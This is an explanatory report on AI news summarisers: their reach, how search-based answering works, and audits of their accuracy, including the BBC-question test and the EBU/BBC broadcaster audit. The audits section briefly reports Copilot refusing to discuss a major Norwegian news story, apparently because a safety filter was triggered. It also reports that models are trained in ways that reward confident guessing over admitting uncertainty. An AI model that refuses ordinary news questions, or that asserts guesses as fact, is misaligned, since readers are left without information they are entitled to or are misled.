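# What happens when people get their news from a few AI summarisers

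## How AI summaries became a way to get the news

An AI summariser is a product that uses a language model to write answers to questions about current events. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI-written paragraph that now appears above the links on many Google results pages. A reader who once learned of a court ruling from a newspaper, or from a feed that shared the newspaper's story, can now read a text about it written seconds earlier, often from several outlets' work. Only a minority of people get news this way on purpose. Far more come across such text while searching for something, so the two groups should be counted separately.

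### Why a language model has to search for the news

A language model is a program that predicts which words come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good, and then stop changing those numbers. To answer a question, the model adds one word or piece of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Anything it can state about the world without outside help comes from patterns it learned in training.

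A model's training text ends at a certain date, which developers call the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 has no information about the Iran war of 2026, even if it can describe the region's history well. It also has little about the last weeks before the cutoff, because much of what people write about an event appears long after it. Training a large model takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, so no company trains a new one every day. If a user asks about yesterday's news and the model has no other source, the reply may be a statement that it has no information, an account of how things stood before the cutoff, or a plausible invention.

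AI companies get round this by having the product search first. It looks for pages on the web or in an index and gives the model their text along with the user's question, and the model writes from both. This step, called retrieval, made chatbots a possible source of news. ChatGPT could not access the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and its training text ended in 2021. OpenAI tested web browsing with paying users in 2023 and opened search to everyone over the winter of 2024–25.

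### Where people meet the summaries

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Perplexity are stand-alone products that people open on purpose. The user types or speaks a question, reads the answer and can ask follow-up questions. Pollsters mostly call these assistants chatbots.

An AI Overview is a summary that Google writes with its own model and places on the results page, whether or not the person searching wanted one. Google launched the feature for American users in May 2024. By March 2026 it had reached every country in the Reuters Institute's yearly news survey except France, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), though Google mostly withholds Overviews from searches about breaking news. AI Mode, which Google added in 2025, is a fully conversational version of search and is close to being an assistant. Microsoft's Bing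 and the South Korean portal Naver also show AI summaries.

AI summaries of news also appear in browsers and on phones. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser can condense the article open on the screen. Apple's software can combine several alerts from news apps into a single line on an iPhone, so the reader sees a headline in words no editor approved.

Felix Simon and two colleagues surveyed people in nine countries in the late summer of 2026 and found that 57% had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine during the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). A fifth had seen a bullet-point AI summary that a publisher had chosen to put on a news story. In the same survey, 25% had seen AI summaries on their devices and 21% on social media or messaging apps, according to the research notes in fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

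### Who asks a chatbot for news

The widest evidence on deliberate use comes from the Digital News Report, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford publishes every June. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. Those markets hold more than half the world's population, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The "global" figures are averages across markets, so Greece counts about as much as India. The survey also misses people who are offline.

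The share of people who use a chatbot for news weekly rose from 7% to 10% in one year, but only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% among the youngest adults and 5% among the oldest. It grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34, rising four points.

Age only partly explains who uses chatbots for news, because interest in news also matters a great deal. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 38% of people who use chatbots for news are "news lovers", who follow the news often and with interest, compared with 22% of all respondents. Use is also higher on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the researchers attribute to greater interest in news at both ends. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), co-author Amy Ross Arguedas suggests that interest matters because a person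 has to open the chatbot and type something in. So the typical user in early 2026 already read, watched and searched a lot, and had other accounts of an event to compare with the chatbot's.

Use of chatbots for news doubled in Spain, South Korea (to 14%) and Greece (to 12%), but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) puts the American figure at 6% and the British one at 4%, the lowest of all 48. Chatbots tend to catch on more as a news source where people already get their news through search, social media and video platforms than where they go straight to an outlet's own site.

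Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 54% of adults there use AI tools, so a general dislike of AI does not explain the British figure. Britons mostly use these tools for things other than news.

Later surveys suggest that the flat spell in the United States may be over. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports on an August 2026 poll by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the poll, 15% of American adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Differences in wording and timing could explain why the Reuters Institute found flat use. It asked about the past week, while Pew asked how often people get news this way, and only 3% answered "often". The Reuters Institute also surveyed people in January and February, so it would have missed any growth in the spring and summer. Still,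 65% of Americans never get news from a chatbot, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news.

Simon's survey points the same way as Pew's. Across six countries, the share of people using AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Weekly use of AI for any purpose grew by many more percentage points. It rose from 18% to 34% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and reached 51% by 2026, according to Simon. Roughly one in six weekly users therefore uses these tools for news. News use may or may not follow as general use spreads.

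### What they ask, and whether they believe the answer

Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking a follow-up question about a story (42%). Other uses are getting the latest news (35%), asking for a summary (34%), getting help in judging whether a source is reliable (33%) and making a story easier to understand (30%). People could name more than one use.

Most of these requests start from a story the user has already seen elsewhere. The exception is asking for the latest news, which 35% of the group do. Since the group is a tenth of the public, that is three or four people in a hundred. The others use chatbots more to follow up on news than to get it, though those who ask a chatbot whether an outlet is reliable are relying on it for a fairly important judgement.

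What people ask AI for when they get news varies by country, in ways that fit each country's media. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people rely on news aggregators, the top request is for the latest news. In Britain and Canada, it is for summaries. Requests for help judging sources rank high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

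When asked why they use chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said it was faster than the alternatives. About a third named help with complicated stories, a compilation from different outlets, or translation into their own language. Few news sites offer translation, which helps people who cannot read the original coverage. Reliability is a less common reason. In Simon's survey, which asked about AI in general, 64% said they used it for speed and ease, and 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

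Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across the whole public, 20% trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Chatbot use is higher in countries where trust in chatbots is higher, and this link is stronger than it is for social media.

The Reuters Institute interprets the gap as a sign that users think the products do reasonably well. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it, and a survey taken at a single moment cannot separate the two effects. Users' satisfaction also doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because readers rarely check an answer that sounds right.

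Simon found an even higher figure, with 72% of those who used AI for news trusting it. The difference from 44% is probably due to the question asked, since people tend to rate answers they have received themselves more highly than a whole category of product. But 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

### Summaries that nobody asked for

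All the figures on chatbots leave out the larger audience, which is people who read AI summaries on search pages. The Reuters Institute says its questions cover stand-alone products such as ChatGPT but not the AI text on a search page. Someone who has never opened a chatbot, and would tell a pollster they get no news from AI, may still read an AI Overview several times a day.

Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults come across AI summaries in search at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. Seeing a summary is different from reading it, but Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60% of American adults read AI Overviews.

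These figures cover every kind of search, including recipes and train times, so they don't show how many people get news from a summary. They still matter for news because search is one of the main ways people find it. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. In a 2025 Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 28% of Americans said they turn first to a search engine for information about a breaking event, while 36% go to a news organisation they prefer and 1% to a chatbot.

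Google's practice of holding back Overviews on breaking stories is therefore important, because it keeps AI text away from many people when a model is most likely to lack good pages to draw on. The practice doesn't cover the background questions people ask a day later, such as why a government fell or what a ruling means.

### How few "a few" is

In February 2026 Pew asked American adults which chatbots they ever use, for any purpose. The Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives these shares for the main general assistants:

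| Assistant | Company | US adults who ever use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 44% |
| Gemini | Google | 24% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 17% |
| Meta AI | Meta | 14% |
| Grok | Elon Musk's AI company | 8% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 6% |

About half of American adults use a chatbot, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Close to nine in ten of those users have used ChatGPT. Across the six countries for which fg-zettelkasten has a three-year record, ChatGPT's weekly reach rose from 22% to 34% in the past year, and people who use AI weekly use about two systems on average.

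Use for news may follow a different pattern, but the one ranking from a news survey looks similar. The Star's *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* (2025), an account of the previous year's Digital News Report, ranks ChatGPT first, Gemini second and Meta's Llama third.

Google's position is stronger than the table suggests because, besides owning the second most used assistant, it decides when an AI summary appears on its results page, which feature it offers there and which pages the summary links to. OpenAI and Google therefore produce most of the AI text about current events that an American is likely to see.

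### From an event to a reader, and back

Suppose a town council votes to close a swimming pool. A reporter attends the meeting, calls the councillor who changed sides and writes a six-hundred-word story, which the local paper publishes that night. The next day a resident asks an AI assistant why the pool is closing. The assistant's search may find the paper's story, a rewrite of it on another site, or a two-year-old article about an earlier plan. The assistant writes a few sentences based on whatever the search finds and usually attaches links.

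The resident reads the answer and perhaps tells a neighbour, who has asked the same product the same question and read much the same thing. If the resident follows a link, the visit can bring the paper advertising income or, now and then, a subscription. AI companies also pay a few publishers for their stories under contract. If no one clicks and the paper has no contract, it earns nothing from the answer, though it paid for the reporter's evening of work.

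## How a news answer is made and where it goes wrong

To answer a news question, an AI summariser decides whether to search, rewrites the question as search terms, ranks the pages that come back, picks passages from them, writes the text and attaches links. A mistake at any step can give the reader a fluent answer that is wrong, usually with no sign of which step failed.

In February 2026 researchers asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. BBC Arabic had put the number at around 180,000, about 70% of the population. GPT-5 answered roughly 50,000 and cited a Ukrainian news site. That site and another that GPT-5 listed both had 50,000 in their headlines, probably because they had covered an earlier stage of the evacuation.

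The question came from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models from four companies on 2,100 questions. On each of the 14 days from 9 to 22 February, the researchers collected the top fifteen stories from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, turned the day's stories into 25 questions per service. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation, and had five possible answers in the language of the story. All six models answered with web search on. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong.

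### Deciding what to search for

ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also turn search on manually. Without a search, the model can draw only on its training.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether models choose to search, using 200 questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of them. Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, searched for only 20%, though it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. Of the 152 questions it didn't search for, it said it lacked the information for 90 and picked an answer from memory for the other 62.

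Some of the contrast comes from the test itself. The researchers meant to tell the models to search only for current or obscure facts, but a coding error left GPT-5 mini without that instruction. Grok 4 Fast received it and searched anyway, so the products do seem to differ. Wording also mattered. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". On the rest, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did clearly worse on a score that rewards searching when it is needed. A resident who asks why the pool is closing, without adding "this week", may be more likely to get an answer from the model's memory.

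When a product searches the web, it rarely uses the reader's exact words. In OpenAI's example, a person asks about the latest cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search company the terms "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results and then send narrower queries. It may also use the person's rough location and saved details from earlier chats. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode send several related queries at once, which the company calls "query fan-out". A question about a weedy lawn, for instance, leads to separate searches on herbicides, weeding without chemicals and prevention.

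Rewriting a question helps when it is vague, but it adds terms the reader never typed and usually never sees. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong date as an example of a fault at this stage. If the model adds last year's date to a search about this year's floods, it will get results about last year's floods.

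### Finding and ranking pages

The search runs over an index, a stored collection of pages that a company's crawler has visited. For a page to appear in Google's AI features, it must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in search results with a snippet, and its site must not have opted out of those features. Publishers can also block crawlers. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never linked to the BBC in the February test. It still got 90.4% of the questions right, so most of the facts were available on other sites.

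A page in the index still has to rank high enough for the model to receive it. According to a 2025 American court opinion quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google supplies Gemini with search results through a system called FastSearch. It is faster than ordinary Google search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. Gemini may therefore write from poorer results than a reader would see on Google's results page.

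Poor search results can make a model less accurate than it would be without searching. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, 144 hard questions about facts that change over days or weeks. It got 70.1% right with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% with no search. With two outside search tools, it got 41.0% (Tavily) and 36.1% (DuckDuckGo). The weaker results evidently led the model to get some questions wrong that it would have got right without searching.

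Ranking errors are hard to spot when the wrong page covers the same subject as the right one. One question in the February test concerned an Azerbaijani man who had signed a contract to fight for Russia. BBC Russian reported that the contract listed tank division, infantry and grenadier as military specialisations. GPT-5 relied on another outlet's story about the same man and replaced "grenadier" with "driver".

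### Picking passages and writing

The pages that reach the model often conflict, and it has to settle on one version. When the researchers asked for the previous year's American tariff revenue, Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It chose $320 billion, which included excise duties, whereas the BBC had reported $240 billion.

Summarisers also get units wrong. The BBC reported that the Canadian television drama *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5 million an episode, which is about US$3.6 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the two figures on different sites, mistook the US dollar figure for Canadian dollars and answered C$3.6 million.

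Sometimes the model works out a detail instead of finding it. During a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a town councillor waited for news of his wife, which the BBC reported came after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro added the reported length of the lockdown to its start time and answered 15:30. That sounds reasonable, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Some answers marked wrong would not have misled readers. GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service sits under the Cabinet Secretariat, but entered the letter of a different option. Grok 4 used season-by-season figures from Wikipedia to put the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* at 4.95 million, and chose "five million". The BBC article gave the figure as "about six million", so Grok's answer counted as wrong, though it may well be more accurate.

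### Attaching links

Suzgun and colleagues told six models to cite their sources and found no reliable relation between how often a model cited and how accurate it was. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in only 84.7% and ranked third.

OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer. This would catch an invented figure, but it would not have helped with the Moroccan question, because the model had accurately copied its source, which had 50,000 in the headline. A reader could only have found the error by looking for a later report.

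### How often the answers were right

The first two columns below show the main results. The other two come from 6 April 2026, when the researchers gave the models a single day's questions once with the five answer options and once without. Three AI models graded the open answers, so the last column is a range. Those figures are on the project page for *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues.

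| Model | February, all languages | February, Hindi only | 6 April, with options | 6 April, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 78.0–78.7% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 92.7% | 78.7–79.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.3% | 75.3–76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 81.3% | 64.7–66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 69.3% | 45.3–47.3% |

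The best models' February scores are a large improvement. On an earlier test of current-events questions, the best systems with search scored roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The comparison is loose because the earlier questions came from weekly news quizzes, but the change of test can't explain the whole gain.

Readers don't get five answers to choose from, though. Without those options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average, from 86.9% to about 71%. A list lets a model rule out answers that don't fit, even if its search found little. Gemini 3 Pro's April figures are probably too high, because technical failures removed its Hindi and French questions. Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but this test graded only one fact in each. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, who also judged sourcing and context, found that four assistants misrepresented the news 45% of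 the time, according to DW.

The models rely heavily on search to answer questions about fresh news. When the researchers switched off search for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got an average of 12.2 wrong, up from 0.8. Even without search, the models beat the 20% expected from guessing because many questions were about new developments in long-running stories.

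A low error rate still adds up. Suppose that someone asks five questions a day, and that each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever happened with the others. The chance that all 35 answers in a week are right is 0.95 to the power 35, or about 17%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Someone who asks five news questions a day would get an average of 1.75 wrong answers a week at a 5% error rate, and about five at GPT-5's rate of 15%. Five questions a day is a lot. Someone who asks one a day has a 30% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a week at the 5% rate. Errors also cluster in particular subjects, so some readers would see many and others almost none.

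The February scores are an imperfect measure of how accurate today's assistants are. All the questions came from BBC stories, which are easy to find and often repeated by other outlets, so a story that only a local paper covered would probably be harder. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also finished first, by 0.6 points. The researchers think any advantage from this is small, but it could still explain such a small lead. They had no human readers answer the same questions, so nobody knows how a person with a search engine would have done.

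The models tested are also old now. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, two months before the test, and its help pages now list GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5's low score is therefore weak evidence about what ChatGPT users were getting even in February. The researchers also used the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps.

### Which job fails most

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

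| Cause | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a related source with different details |
| Answer format | 9.2% | The information was right but the reply did not fit the required form |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model replaced evidence with its own reasoning |
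| Wrong entity | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
| Misreading | 3.3% | The model had the right source and took the wrong answer from it |
| Wrong time | 1.8% | The model confused dates or used outdated information |
| Lost qualifier | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

The two search-related causes make up 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right source accounts for only 49 answers out of 12,600. The researchers conclude that better indexing and ranking would improve news answers more than better language models would.

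The sorting is approximate. All three AI judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and a search failure can be hard to tell from a bad choice of what to use. The researchers present the tariff answer and the *Heated Rivalry* answer as failures of retrieval and grounding, but in both cases the model had found the BBC's figure and didn't use it.

Nobody seems to have rerun the February test on newer models. The closest newer check, by Hu and colleagues, points to the opposite conclusion. They took wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked whether each model had retrieved the pages it needed. Then they gave the model only those pages and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they put the other search results back. If it then failed again, the extra pages had misled it. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures they examined involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% a mistake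 during or before it, with some answers counting as both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Each February question was about one detail in that day's news. Hu and colleagues chose harder questions about facts that had changed while the older versions stayed online, and many of these require evidence from several pages. Their sample is also small, with at most 43 wrong answers from GPT-5.4. For a council vote that one newspaper covered, finding the article is probably still the hard part. For a war or an election with hundreds of conflicting reports, the model is more likely to find the right page but base its answer on another.

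A further experiment tested what causes models to give wrong answers when they already have the right page. GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with only the correct pages and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated ones. Adding newer pages on slightly different subjects lowered the score to 55.6%. Adding invented facts and old claims with new dates lowered it to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses lowered it to 34.0%. Having a model filter out unsuitable pages before GPT-5.4 mini answered raised the 43.1% to 57.6%, so part of the weakness can be fixed without a new model.

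The models relied heavily on source labels. In a related test, the researchers swapped the site names between reliable and unreliable sources without changing the text of the pages, and accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Trusting a known outlet is sensible, and human readers do it too, but it means an answer can depend more on where a claim appears than on whether other pages support it.

### Why Hindi answers were worse

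Every model in the February test did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, about 16% of Hindi answers were wrong, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

The models read and write Hindi well, so the researchers blame a switch to English sources. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's working merchant sailors are Indian. Asked for the figure in Hindi, GPT-5 drew on an English-language shipping industry site and answered 10%. That answer was plausible, since English-language sources commonly give 10% to 12%, and the question did not mention the BBC. But a Hindi speaker following up the BBC's story would have got a different number, with little to indicate that it came from elsewhere.

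The links fit this account. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. But it made up only 3.1% of the links. The pattern was similar for Russian questions, where English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together made up 5.4% of the links and the leading Russian-language outlet 2.2%, yet accuracy was 89.9%. English sources therefore can't explain the whole gap.

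More likely, the search finds too little good Hindi material and makes up the rest with English pages. Search added only 15 points to GPT-5's accuracy in Hindi, against 31 in English. BBC Hindi also runs more local, transport and education news, on which the models do worse in every language, though Hindi still lagged when the researchers compared stories on the same topic. They sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to a user's location, so someone in India might get more Hindi pages and a better answer.

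### Questions with a mistake in them

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues took questions from the American and Canadian set and changed one fact in each to give it a false premise. For example, the BBC had reported one group's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation instead. The model could choose a sixth option to reject the other five answers.

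| Model | Ordinary questions right | Altered questions right | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than chance, which is about 17% with six options. When the researchers asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who they said had just died aged 84, it gave the name and linked to pages that confirmed it. The man who had died was his father, the civil-rights leader. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases.

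Detecting the mistake in a question and choosing the right answer turned out to be separate skills. A model has to compare the question with what it has found and point out the conflict to do the first, and find the true facts and choose accordingly to do the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected the mistake but still picked a wrong option. Grok 4 often picked the right option without mentioning the mistake, apparently because its search had found the true facts.

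Readers may benefit more from a warning that their question rests on a doubtful premise than from a correct answer without one, which leaves the mistaken belief in place. Once warned, they can check the premise, even if the rest of the answer is wrong.

These scores come from 100 English questions per model, which another AI model wrote as traps. Ordinary slips of memory may be easier to catch, and nobody has measured how many real news questions contain them. A request to do a task can also contain a false premise, which the model may not correct. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests such requests, for example one to summarise the educational philosophy of Stanford's current president, Elon Musk. Its main finding is that routine tasks make models less likely to correct an error. Drafting a post about a news event is one such task.

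## What audits of news answers have measured

The test with 2,100 BBC questions was an audit, meaning that outsiders put a fixed set of questions to AI summarisers and graded the answers by stated criteria. The four best models got more than 90% of the questions right. In an audit that public broadcasters had run about nine months earlier, 45% of the answers had a serious fault. Most of the gap between the two results comes from how the two teams built their tests.

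### How auditors build a test

An audit's results depend a good deal on which questions the auditors choose. Auditors can collect questions that people type into search engines, or write questions that are easy to grade because they have one checkable answer. Some write trick questions to find weaknesses. Questions about a war that began last week will produce many more errors than questions about settled facts.

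Results also depend on which product the auditors tested, because "ChatGPT" can mean a free app, a paid app or a developer interface. Companies change their products every few months, so the date auditors collected the answers is more useful to a reader than the date they published the results.

Auditors then decide which faults to mark down, because an answer can have the right facts and still link to a page that doesn't contain them, or leave out one side of a dispute. MJRC, a media research centre, had subject experts in 15 countries score free assistants for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. An accurate but one-sided answer could lose marks under that scoring that it would keep in a factual quiz.

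Auditors also have to decide how bad a fault must be before it counts. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* covered the 2024 British general election and rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers correct and the rest partly correct or false. Its researchers warned that other ways of assessing accuracy would give different results.

### The broadcasters' audit of 2025

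One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025 and published the results that October.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 questions, which the organisers took from audiences' real searches. Examples are "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Who is the Pope?" The organisers favoured stories that most of the broadcasters had covered and did not consider how hard the questions were. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the extra ones. The headline percentages cover only the shared questions.

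The broadcasters used the free versions with default settings and typed each question into a new conversation. They put an instruction before each question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see what assistants do with their reporting. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day it was given, without knowing which assistant had produced it.

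They graded accuracy (with a separate mark for direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and "editorialisation", meaning a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue is a fault with a material effect, which for accuracy means an error that could materially mislead a reader.

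One ChatGPT answer shows why context is on the list. It told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implies a share of 11%, but among the events studied it was 86%.

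Other complaints concern smaller details. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had been convicted of the murder, but they had reopened it while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called this materially inaccurate and unfair to the police, though some readers would call it a minor mistake about the order of events.

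Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows the share with a significant issue in each main category. The second-to-last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
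| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Counting general accuracy and quotations together, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the four assistants' rates were within four percentage points of one another.

Gemini did by far the worst overall because of its sourcing, though it had the fewest serious errors of general fact. In 42% of its answers it linked to no specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting Radio France beside a link to another site. The EBU suspects that the added instruction, which named a broadcaster, may have led Gemini to credit that broadcaster without linking to it. If so, the test overstates how often ordinary users would see this problem, since few people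 name a broadcaster when they ask a question. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

The results also depended heavily on the question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, detailed figures and disputed judgements.

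The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions. The organisers list several possible causes, including the amount of material online in each language and differences in how strictly people graded. The study cannot separate these causes, so it gives no sound basis for ranking countries.

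### Altered quotations and misplaced confidence

Readers tend to treat words inside quotation marks as exact. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity produced three quotations, two of which appear in none of the cited sources. The third closely paraphrased a real statement by Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union. She had said that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation".

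Another error probably began with journalists' wording. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had called it "a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT may have combined their words with his.

Assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. A refusal can also be a failure, as when Copilot wouldn't discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, probably because the subject set off a safety filter. Much more often, assistants gave firm answers without grounds. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception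 and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

OpenAI researchers quoted by the EBU blame training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Some audits have the same flaw, since an ordinary multiple-choice test gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

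Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, partly because the links didn't lead to useful sources, so a reader is unlikely to catch these errors by clicking through.

### The BBC's two rounds

The broadcasters' audit grew out of a smaller one, for which the BBC collected answers to 100 news questions in December 2024. According to PPC Land, 51% of the answers had significant issues, 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the share with significant issues ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini.

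Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its figures allow a comparison over time.

| Significant issues, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The assistants probably improved in those six months. The BBC used paid or business versions of three of the four products in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round look worse. But the organisers of the second round had to set the questions further in advance, so it included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest. The samples were also small, at 362 and 237 answers, so chance alone could produce a six-point change in accuracy, though hardly a fourteen-point change overall.

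The share of Gemini's answers with serious accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure.

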